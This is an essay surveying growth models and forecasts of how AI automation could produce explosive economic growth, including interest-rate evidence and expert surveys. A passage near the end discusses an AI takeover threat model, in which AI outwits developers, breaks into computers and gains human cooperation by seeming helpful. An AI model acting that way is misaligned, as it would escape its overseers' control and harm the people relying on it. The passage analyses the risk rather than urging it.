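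In 1965, Herbert Simon expected machines that could do all human work, but he did not expect much faster productivity growth. Nordhaus disagrees, and notes that Simon's analysis could not handle rapidly improving capital whose share of income keeps rising. Once that share approaches 100 percent, the slow growth of the human workforce no longer limits output growth. But even then, productivity growth could remain modest if the number of machines grows slowly.

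### Growth when machines do everything

If machines can do all the work, twice as many machines produce twice as much, and output *Y* becomes proportional to capital *K*:

Y = AK

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory, interpret *A* as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If people save and invest a fraction *s* of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate is

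sA − δ

For the United States, Jones and Tonetti assume that investment is 20 percent of GDP, that the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, so that *A* is 0.4, and that 5 percent of it wears out each year. This gives

0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3%

On these figures, the economy would grow about as fast without human workers as it does with them. The table shows growth for other saving rates and for capital that takes less time to produce output worth as much as itself.

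| Share of output saved | Capital worth 2.5 years' output | Capital worth 1 year's output | Capital worth 6 months' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 15% | 35% |
| 40% | 11% | 35% | 75% |
| 60% | 19% | 55% | 115% |

For growth to exceed 30 percent a year at today's saving rate, the capital stock would have to be worth less than seven months' output. At today's ratio of capital to output, people would instead have to save almost 88 percent of their income.

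Both changes are possible. The present capital stock includes houses and other things that a machine workforce would not need. Saving might also rise, since Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live on income from capital save more than people who live on wages. But computers wear out or become obsolete much faster than the average piece of capital. If 30 percent of the capital disappeared each year, growth in the top right cell would fall from 35 percent to 10 percent.

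Better technology is a third way to speed up growth. If *A* grows, its growth rate adds to output growth, and each machine also builds new machines faster. If total factor productivity (TFP) rose by 1 percent a year, as it has recently, growth in the fully automated economy would start at 4 percent and take about 145 years to reach 30 percent. If automated research raised TFP by 10 percent a year, growth would start at 13 percent and pass 30 percent after twelve years.

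Trammell and Korinek expect full automation to accelerate growth radically under almost any standard assumptions, unless the saving rate is negligible or *A* is very low. Current American figures are closer to those exceptions than you would expect from their general conclusion, so growth would depend heavily on how productive the machines are and how fast research improves them.

### When the machines become worth buying

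Hanson modelled the arrival of machines that can do human work in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise as computers improve. Later, computers do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices do. The number of machine workers grows very rapidly, and the economic growth rate increases tenfold or more.

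Trammell and Korinek present a simpler model inspired by Hanson's. Firms can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that replace them. As the economy grows, each worker has more equipment and earns a higher wage, until buying a robot costs less than hiring a person. If capital earns a third of income, this happens when the equipment per worker is worth half as much as a robot.

In this model, firms that own $400,000 worth of equipment per worker will start buying robots that cost $800,000. If a robot costs $1.6 million and equipment per worker grows by 2 percent a year, they will start in about 35 years, even if the robot never gets cheaper. Slow growth delays automation in the model but cannot prevent it, as long as someone can build a robot that can do all human work at some fixed price.

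However, the first such robots would do little for growth. In the same equations, as robots come to outnumber people, output per unit of capital falls towards a third of its earlier level, because capital has to supply the labour as well as the equipment. A capital stock that used to be worth 2.5 years of output is then worth 7.5. With 20 percent saving, new investment equals only 2.7 percent of the capital stock each year, while 5 percent wears out, so a workforce of robots could not replace itself without output from human workers.

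So there can be a long gap between when machines can do every job at a competitive price and when growth explodes. Hanson gets a large acceleration because he assumes computer prices keep falling very fast, which shortens this gap.

### Automation one task at a time

Machines are unlikely to master every task at the same moment. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), modelled an economy that automates its tasks gradually. Tasks are weak links, and people concentrate on whatever machines cannot yet do. Each time the number of human tasks halves, twice as many people are available for each one that remains. With enough capital for the automated tasks, output per person grows at the rate

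x / (1 − σ)

where *x* is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.3, automating 1.4 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2 percent.

Automation can continue for a century without speeding up growth if machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The number of tasks automated each year falls, but each one matters more because it is scarcer. To raise growth to 30 percent a year, machines would have to take over about 21 percent of the remaining tasks annually.

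The process can go on forever if machines never take over the last task. If they do, people are no longer the scarce input, and output becomes proportional to capital. People might keep inventing new tasks for themselves, as they have in the past, but Trammell and Korinek argue that human abilities are finite, so machines that had all of them could do any new task a person could.

Growth can also explode before machines have taken over everything, if they do enough of the research. Better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for machines that do more research. Suppose that machines account for the same share *a* of costs in production and in research, and that this share stays constant. A 1 percent improvement in technology then leads to *a*/(1 − *a*) percent more research effort. In the notation of the idea production function, technology needs (1 − φ)/λ percent more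 research effort for each further 1 percent of improvement. Growth explodes if the first number exceeds the second:

a / (1 − a) > (1 − φ) / λ

Bloom and his co-authors' work on falling research productivity suggests that the right-hand side is about three. Machines would then have to account for more than 75 percent of costs. Jones and Tonetti measure capital's current share at 42 percent.

The threshold would be lower if research got harder more slowly. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as their number grew. Copies of one excellent AI model would not decline in ability this way. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate, which adjusts for the decline, lowers the threshold to about 63 percent. But a constant share *a* requires an elasticity of exactly one. If tasks are weak links, machines have to keep taking on new tasks just to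 maintain their share.

Davidson's 2021 report explains why so many models produce explosive growth once machines replace people. Today, if capital receives a third of income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter. When capital can do everything, doubling it doubles output, and using some of that output for research makes all the capital more productive too. Bloom and his co-authors' estimate implies that permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise productivity by about 26 percent. Doubling both capital and research would then multiply output by about 2.5, and the next doubling would come sooner.

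*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives three possible causes of explosive growth: these increasing returns, a very fast increase in the number of AI workers, and a burst of output if a large part of the economy were automated within a short period. The burst does not require full automation. If machines took ten years to eliminate the weak links behind 95 percent of costs, output would rise 3.6-fold (at an elasticity of 0.3), or 14 percent a year, and growth would then slow.

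"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" considers nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth and finds most of them unlikely to settle the question. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it. It leaves open how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks would limit production and how fast automation would happen.

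### Automating research first

AI may automate research before most other work, because much of research is done on a computer. In Trammell and Korinek's calculations, automating research alone has a small effect on long-run growth. Suppose capital can do all research but production still requires people. With the estimate from Bloom and his co-authors, technology then grows in the long run at half the rate of the human workforce instead of a third. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

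Economic change could still be very fast for a while, because firms could move a lot of computing power into research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that rate, it could support about 640 million virtual researchers after five years.

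This estimate assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Nordhaus uses about 10¹⁸, which would reduce the estimate from 10 million researchers to 10,000. At the recent pace, this thousandfold difference would mean a delay of a little over eight years. The brain's speed is also an uncertain guide, because AI software may need much more or much less computing than a brain for the same work.

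Software research may also have unusually good returns. According to Trammell and Korinek, the computing needed for many AI abilities has halved roughly every year, even though the number of AI researchers has not doubled every year. If automated researchers could keep up this pace, each software improvement would make them effective enough to produce an even larger one. The effective number of researchers could then grow explosively without better chips.

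Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to several fields of research that speed one another up. Their model includes technological feedback, such as better software speeding up research on chips and better chips speeding up research on software. It also includes economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research in every field. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

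A simplified example with two fields shows why the connections matter. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software leads to research that improves software by a further 0.8 percent and chips by 0.3 percent. A 1 percent improvement in chips likewise leads to a further 0.5 percent in chips and 0.4 percent in software. Neither field could explode by itself, because each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. With *m* for these effects, the two fields together explode if

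(1 − m₁₁)(1 − m₂₂) < m₁₂m₂₁

Here the left side is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the right side is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The fields' effects on each other are just large enough to make every round larger than the last, so estimates made for one industry at a time can miss an explosion.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. With complete automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors, it reaches a singularity within six years. The six years begin when software research is fully automated, and the result does not predict when that will happen. The recent trends also occurred while AI companies were increasing their spending on computing very fast, which may not last.

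The result seems to contradict Jones and Tonetti's finding that infinite software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Much of the difference arises because Jones and Tonetti's static formula holds every other technology fixed, while Davidson and his co-authors let better software improve other technologies. But weak links may exist within research too. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

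By the weak-links formula, if AI did 80 percent of research, measured by cost, infinitely well, and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks were 0.3, research output would only double, because the remaining tasks would be a bottleneck. Output would rise tenfold if all the researchers whom AI replaced moved to those tasks and were equally good at them. Either increase would be very large by historical standards, but neither would cause an explosion on its own.

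Davidson and his co-authors reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Their disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore about whether AI will take over the remaining human tasks before those tasks slow everything down.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future of the American economy with a model that includes both weak links and automated research. In the model, people invest constant fractions of output in capital and in research. New ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive, so firms automate more and more tasks. The same process automates research, because it uses the same mix of tasks as everything else.

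In the March 2026 version of the paper, the elasticity between tasks is again 0.3, population grows by 1 percent a year, and people get better at each task by 0.5 percent a year. Research becomes harder at the rate that Bloom and his co-authors found. Jones and Tonetti fit the pattern of automation to ChatGPT's estimates that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

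They consider two rates of progress. In the slow scenario, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business. In the fast scenario, the gap is 9.5 points throughout the economy, as it has been in the computer industry. For each, they consider three assumptions about the last tasks.

| Tasks machines can eventually do | Capital's share of income | Growth in the slow scenario | Growth in the fast scenario |
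|---|---|---|---|
| All | Rises to 100% | Explodes, but after more than 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Nearly all, with the human part shrinking towards zero | Settles at about 36% | Rises very slowly towards 19% | Also explodes |
| All but 3% | Falls to zero | Rises for at least 75 years, then falls to about 0.5% | Rises sharply, then falls to a low rate |

In the slow scenario, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are just 13 percent richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. The three assumptions about the last tasks produce almost identical paths for the next 75 years, so people living through that period could not tell from growth figures whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or stagnation.

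In the fast scenario, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, when people are 2.4 times as rich as on the old trend. In newer results for this scenario, from slides for a talk Jones gave in May 2026, growth starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, about a third above the earlier figure for 2040. The slow scenario hardly changed. The paper is still a preliminary draft.

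Both simulations begin in 2020, so the fast scenario requires growth of more than 4 percent a year from then on. American productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since 2019. Unless the statistics are badly wrong, the fast scenario has not begun. If it began today and took the same 40 years, income would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

When the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, everything depends on how strong the feedback is. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number, Φ. A 1 percent increase in total output pays for research that eventually raises output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is below one, long-run growth per person is

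Φn / (1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth. In the slow scenario Φ is 0.95, which gives 0.95 × 1% / 0.05, or 19 percent. In the fast scenario it is 2.06, and growth explodes.

The 19 percent figure is extremely sensitive to small changes in Φ. If Φ were 0.90, the formula would give 9 percent, and at 1.00 or more it gives explosive growth. The March paper's calculation also seems to contain an error. With the listed elasticity of 0.3, its formula for capital's long-run share gives 41 percent instead of the stated 36, which would raise Φ to about 1.14. An elasticity of 0.2, the value Bayesian Investor quotes from a later version, would give 36 percent.

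Still, with Φ at 1.14 and initial growth of 2 percent, an explosion would be more than 300 years away, according to Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the time until income becomes infinite. This is the formula for hyperbolic growth, with Φ as the exponent *p*. For the fast scenario it gives 23 years, but the full simulation takes about 40, because the formula leaves out the time needed to automate the last weak links.

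### How fast will machines reach the last tasks?

Coey objects that the simulations extrapolate from decades of data and leave out what people have learned about AI in the last three to five years. Coey was criticizing an earlier version, in which output in 2040 was only 4 percent above trend and an explosion might become noticeable some time after 2100. The fast scenario partly addresses the complaint about speed, but two other criticisms still apply.

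The model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so in the model AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves the rest of the economy. This rules out the kind of feedback that Davidson and his co-authors study. AI may also change how research works. φ should rise if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier discoveries, and λ should rise if it helps them explore possibilities more efficiently.

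The model is very sensitive to such changes. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2. With everything else as in the slow scenario, raising φ to −1 would increase Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4, and by the rough formula income would become infinite in a little over a century. Raising φ to zero would increase Φ to 2.85 and shorten the time to 27 years. But nobody has measured such an increase in φ. Coey says it is still early and the evidence is anecdotal.

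Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, thinks his forecast differs from Jones and Tonetti's almost entirely because he expects robots to be able to do general physical work sooner. He expects this around 2030, while the slow scenario implies the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

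McCluskey argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when it began to apply what it learned from one task to others. Before that, each machine did one job, and automation slowed as the easy jobs ran out. Jones and Tonetti's data sources end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of the change. McCluskey also cites METR's measurements, which show a rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and experiments in which learned software let robots handle objects more dexterously.

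The evidence for cognitive work is strong, but McCluskey's claim that it extends to physical work is much less certain. A model can practise programming millions of times at little cost, whereas a robot that practises wiring needs a body, a building and time. McCluskey replies that robot software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more data and computing, and that the rest is ordinary hardware engineering. Even if he is right about the software and a robot can rewire a house in 2030, factories would still have to build many such robots before they could relieve a shortage of electricians.

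McCluskey also argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. That is true of the elasticity between human and machine tasks. But he expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030, and growth would then depend on how easily the economy can replace energy with other inputs.

Jones and Tonetti's position is closer to their critics' than it appears. They treat the two scenarios as extremes and expect the real transition to be a mixture. In both scenarios, the feedback between automation and research eventually dominates unless some essential tasks always need people. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether automating the last tasks will take ten years or a hundred.

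### Energy and materials

AI cannot create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist notes, so a workforce of machines would not remove every limit. Trammell and Korinek doubt that limited resources will halt growth in the foreseeable future, because less than 5 percent of income goes to resources and this share is not clearly rising. The rare-earth metals in electronics are common in low concentrations, so getting more of them mainly requires energy. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use.

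That leaves a lot of room at current growth rates but much less in an explosion. If energy use rose in proportion to output, it would take almost 290 years to increase 5,000-fold at 3 percent growth a year, and about 32 years at 30 percent. Making the economy ten times as energy-efficient would postpone the limit by only nine years at the faster rate. Long before reaching the limit, people would have to cover most of the planet with solar panels, or find other energy sources and some way to get rid of the heat.

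Fixed resources can also slow an explosion in growth without stopping it. Suppose that land and other fixed resources earn a constant 5 percent of income, and machines do everything else. Trammell and Korinek show that output then grows in the long run at 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with about 1.5 times when capital earns a third of income. If technical progress is 1 percent a year, output grows 20 percent a year.

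However, growth would take about 86 years to reach even 10 percent, starting from the same saving rate, depreciation and capital-output ratio as before. Only much faster technical progress would bring explosive growth within a few decades. The constant share of income going to scarce resources is also an assumption. If other inputs turned out to be poor substitutes for them, their share would rise towards 100 percent and growth would eventually stop.

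### Experiments, profits and permission

Faster technical progress needs experiments as well as researchers. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, a million virtual doctors cannot finish it sooner. Trammell and Korinek discuss models in which adding researchers speeds up research only up to a ceiling, perhaps because each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Automation then brings research closer to the ceiling but cannot raise it. The figures from Bloom and his co-authors cannot rule out such a ceiling, because they do not separate λ from φ.

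AI might raise the limit, for example by designing more informative experiments or by working as one large system instead of many separate minds. Trammell and Korinek say people can only speculate about how far this could go. They also suggest that further AI progress may require information from real economic activity, such as what workers learn on the job. Research would then grow in step with output, and surplus virtual scientists would have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce data.

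The need for profit may also limit research. Suppose a project costs $10 million and leads to a product that earns $5 million a year until a better one replaces it. The project makes a profit only if the product stays ahead for more than two years. If automated research made every product obsolete within a year, no private investor would fund the project. In some growth models, this effect prevents explosive growth even when machines do all the research. But governments could fund research, and a company that expected to replace its own products might keep investing.

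Laws can keep people essential where machines could technically replace them. A government might require a person to approve every new drug or power plant, and this approval would become a weak link as everything else sped up. Customers' preferences can have a similar effect. Korinek has suggested that people may still pay to get childcare, religious services, sport and art from other people, and may want humans to oversee AI.

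These exceptions would limit total growth only to the extent that other goods cannot replace them. McCluskey thinks the tasks that are hard to automate will not be the ones needed to expand production. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which machines can build more machines without help, but people are still needed to make consumer goods. If capital always earns a third of the income from making consumer goods, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines, so 30 percent more machines each year would raise consumption by about 10 percent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour were below one, human labour would limit consumption even as the number of machines kept growing.

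## What does growth theory imply about when a singularity could come?

Growth models can estimate when economic growth would speed up, given a date when AI can do most work. The two dates can be decades apart, because people and firms may take years to use AI that widely, and the growth rate may rise later still. Electric motors took about forty years to supply half of factory power, and even then American income per person kept growing by about 2 percent a year.

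Suppose AI can do all cognitive work by 2035 and takes ten years to spread through the economy. Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, implies that even infinite productivity in cognitive work would raise output by only 19 to 78 percent. Annual growth would be about 2 to 6 percentage points higher until 2045, then fall back unless AI had also sped up research or learned to do physical work.

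### Dates from models and trends

The table lists the main dates from the models and extrapolations, with the assumption that matters most for each.

| Source | Event | Date | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Infinite population | 2026 | A larger population always grows faster |
| Davidson and colleagues | Singularity in the model | Within six years of fully automated software research | Recent trends in AI progress continue |
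| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% | By 2040 | Robots can do general physical work around 2030 |
| Roodman | Infinite world output | By 2047 | The long acceleration continues despite falling birth rates |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast scenario | Infinite income | Before 2060 | All machines improve as fast as computers have, and no task always needs people |
| Nordhaus | Growth above 20% | Around 2100 | Capital's share of income keeps rising in a straight line |
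| Jones and Tonetti, slow scenario | Explosive growth | After 2095 | Machines improve at their historical pace, and eventually do every task |
| Hanson (1998) | Start of the fast mode | Around 2150 | The savings ratio keeps rising in a straight line |

The different thresholds explain little of the spread. If growth starts at 2 percent and follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 40 years, it passes 20 percent after 36 years and 30 percent after just over 37. Assumptions about machines matter much more. Jones and Tonetti use the same model to get dates at least 35 years apart, mainly by changing how fast they assume machines improve.

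None of these models can predict when AI will be able to do most work. Roodman, Nordhaus and Hanson extend past trends, so the dates they project would change only slowly even if a new technology made those trends irrelevant. Growth theory is more useful for working out what would follow from a date estimated by other means.

### What experts and economists expect

One source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which surveyed a panel of AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public in April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats 90 percent of professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the people it replaces.

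The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. For the accurate forecasters, or "superforecasters", the median is 2047. News reports often omit the condition that the panel agrees before 2100. Multiplying the 80 percent chance of agreement by the 50 percent chance that it comes by 2050 gives the typical expert roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and an even chance only in the late 2050s.

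AI could meet the definition and still not be worth using, because few firms would pay five times a worker's wage for the same work. That gap might close quickly, though. Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling at least ninefold a year, which would eliminate a fivefold difference in about nine months. The definition also leaves out physical work, and the survey contains no evidence that robots would catch up so quickly.

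The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists and several other groups, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast was growth of 2.5 percent a year in both 2030 and 2050. The paper compares this with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. So the economists expect AI to raise annual growth, but by less than a percentage point.

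The survey also described a world of rapid AI progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms all software engineers, runs companies as well as a very good chief executive, and invents important technologies by itself, while robots do every task in autonomous factories. Economists gave this world a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 in that world was 3.5 percent a year, with an 80 percent range of 1.0 to 7.0 percent.

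The 3.5 percent forecast is close to the 3 percent that the simplest model of full automation gives at today's saving rate, though it seems very low for such a world. The forecast is much harder to defend once the model includes research, because AI that invents important technologies should make each machine more productive.

Some economists said that people would remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy, and that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned trade wars, ageing populations and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. These are better reasons to doubt an acceleration by 2030 than one by 2050. Several also argued that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. That is weak evidence about this scenario, because none of those economies had a workforce of machines.

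Their employment forecasts help explain the modest growth figure. In the rapid scenario, they expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall only from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, twenty years after robots become able to run factories alone. If people still do essential tasks, weak links could hold growth near 3.5 percent. If they work mainly because they like to, or because customers prefer them, the case for slow growth is much weaker.

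### How good have AI forecasts been?

Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. But company leaders were a little too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

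The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

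The Forecasting Research Institute's panel soon made a similar mistake. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would be 80 percent reliable on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects have a better record. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Superforecasters underestimated AI revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. That is still only about 0.1 percent of world output.

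This record is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel's median, but not to expect growth to follow any faster once AGI exists. The record also covers only a short period and includes many tests with easily checked answers. AI has advanced especially fast on such problems, and the scores are weaker evidence about robots or ordinary office work.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, believes that fast progress on problems whose answers can be checked is enough to speed up everything else. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

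Patel reasons that a system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want new ways of understanding, and AI has so far shown little ability to produce deep new questions. AI companies mostly want methods that train better models, whether or not anyone understands why they work, and they can measure the results.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a critic who objects that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because models learn to score well without gaining the intended ability. Patel replies that some measures are hard to game, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. This is plausible for research on training methods, but it is less clear that such measures would lead quickly to systems that can manage a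 building site.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion, Patel (2026) put the same question to Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 review of explosive growth, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself explosively through better software on roughly the same chips and data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent, and thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

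Erdil is the more sceptical of the two, but his median date for full automation is 2040, ten years earlier than the panel's median for non-physical work alone. Growth models can project what would happen after both men's dates. If AI fully automated software research in 2027, the simulation by Davidson and his co-authors would reach a singularity by 2033. If machines could do everything in 2040 and raised productivity by 10 percent a year from then on, growth would pass 30 percent around 2052. Both calculations assume the date for AI, which is the most uncertain step.

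### The argument from interest rates

Financial markets might provide a better forecast, because investors lose money when they are wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so real rates have to rise. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save.

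In Hanson's equation for the supply of savings, the return that savers require is their impatience *p* plus *a* times the growth of consumption, *g*. A yearly chance *m* of extinction works like extra impatience:

r = p + ag + m

With Hanson's parameter values and no risk of extinction, people would require a 33 percent return if everyone knew that consumption would grow by 30 percent a year.

In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

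How much this proves depends on how likely investors think such a change is. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year for 15 years, and there is then a probability *q* that growth jumps to 30 percent for the next 15. With *a* equal to one and continuous compounding, the yearly interest rate on a 30-year bond rises by

−ln(1 − q + q exp(−4.2)) / 30

The 4.2 is 15 years multiplied by the 28 points of extra growth.

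| Probability of explosive growth | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.3 points |
| 100% | 14 points |

Interest rates respond weakly to a small probability of a boom because investors value the bond mostly for the cases in which the boom doesn't happen. In a boom, they would be so rich that the bond's payment would hardly matter to them. A chance of extinction in the fifteenth year would have almost the same effect on rates. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors were not confident of explosive growth, but rates would be almost as low with a 10 percent chance of it as with none. Many people who worry about a singularity would consider 10 percent a very high probability.

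Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The equation assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to richer people, which is reasonable if growth means more of the same goods. But if someone expects medicine in 2045 to offer twenty more years of healthy life, a dollar saved for 2045 could be worth more to them than a dollar spent today.

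The argument also assumes that savers share in the growth. A programmer who expects AI to create enormous wealth for shareholders and eliminate programming jobs has a strong reason to save more. If many workers expect this, their saving pushes interest rates down, even though they expect the economy to boom.

Markets could also be wrong, as Chow and colleagues recognized. An investor who thinks so can bet on higher rates by selling long-term bonds short, but the bet pays only when other investors change their minds, and it can lose money for years before that. The low rates are therefore evidence of what investors believed, but investors had no special knowledge of AI and may not have thought about it much.

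Baker reports that ten-year American interest rates have since risen by one percentage point. If expected growth caused all of that rise, the table's method would translate it into a 13 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent in five years' time.

Borrowing by AI companies could raise interest rates even if nobody expected the whole economy to accelerate. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel 2026), an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, discusses whether more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade might raise rates enough to bankrupt some governments.

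Comparing rates on bonds of different lengths could help distinguish the causes. A borrowing boom that ended in five years should raise ten-year rates more than thirty-year rates. If investors expected explosive growth from about 2040, thirty-year rates should rise while ten-year rates stay about the same. Fear of government default can also raise long-term rates, which would complicate the comparison.

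### Is GDP the right clock?

The interest-rate argument, like most of the models, is about when people become richer. In 2020, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that this may be the wrong date to forecast. He was more concerned with the point after which people can no longer prevent an AI disaster, and he thought it could come before GDP growth accelerates.

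This is possible because the statisticians who compile national accounts generally value research that a company does for itself by what it costs. If AI systems did ten years' worth of research in one year, GDP would include the chips, electricity and salaries, but not the value of the discoveries until the company sold something based on them. A company close to automating its research might also move chips from serving customers to running experiments, which would reduce its sales. The interview with Dylan Patel describes AI companies shifting computing towards training as self-improvement draws nearer.

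Mathematics is an example of how AI's abilities can grow much faster than output. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If mathematical research accounts for 0.02 percent of the economy's costs, the weak-links formula implies that making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 0.01 percent, unless the new theorems improved other technologies. Patel notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do his video editor's job. GDP consists mostly of work like the editor's.

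Kokotajlo now says that people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. If it happened that soon, growth figures at the time would show little besides a boom in data centres. His logic is sound, because a system does not need to raise everyone's income to outwit its developers or break into computers.

The timing of a singularity is much less certain than the argument for one. To take control of the physical world, AI would need factories and power plants, or people willing to work for it. More made a similar argument in 1998. This need could give people time to respond, but it is not clear that they would use it, since AI that seemed helpful might easily get their cooperation. Flat GDP growth is not evidence for either side, because both expect it for the next year or two.

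### Harm without growth

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its harms. AI has to improve almost every essential task to raise output a great deal, but it may have to disrupt only one to do serious damage. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

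The production function behind the weak-links formula shows how unequal the two effects are. The table is for a group of tasks that accounts for 2 percent of costs, with an elasticity of 0.3 and the output of all other tasks held constant.

| Change in the output of these tasks | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Becomes infinite | +0.9% |
| Doubles | +0.7% |
| Falls by half | −3.3% |
| Falls by 90% | −51% |

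The last row probably overstates the damage, because people would move to the failing tasks or find ways around them. The size of the loss also depends on the elasticity. At 0.5, the same 90 percent fall reduces total output by only 15 percent. That is still far more than the 2 percent gain from making the tasks infinitely productive, so the imbalance does not depend on one particular elasticity.

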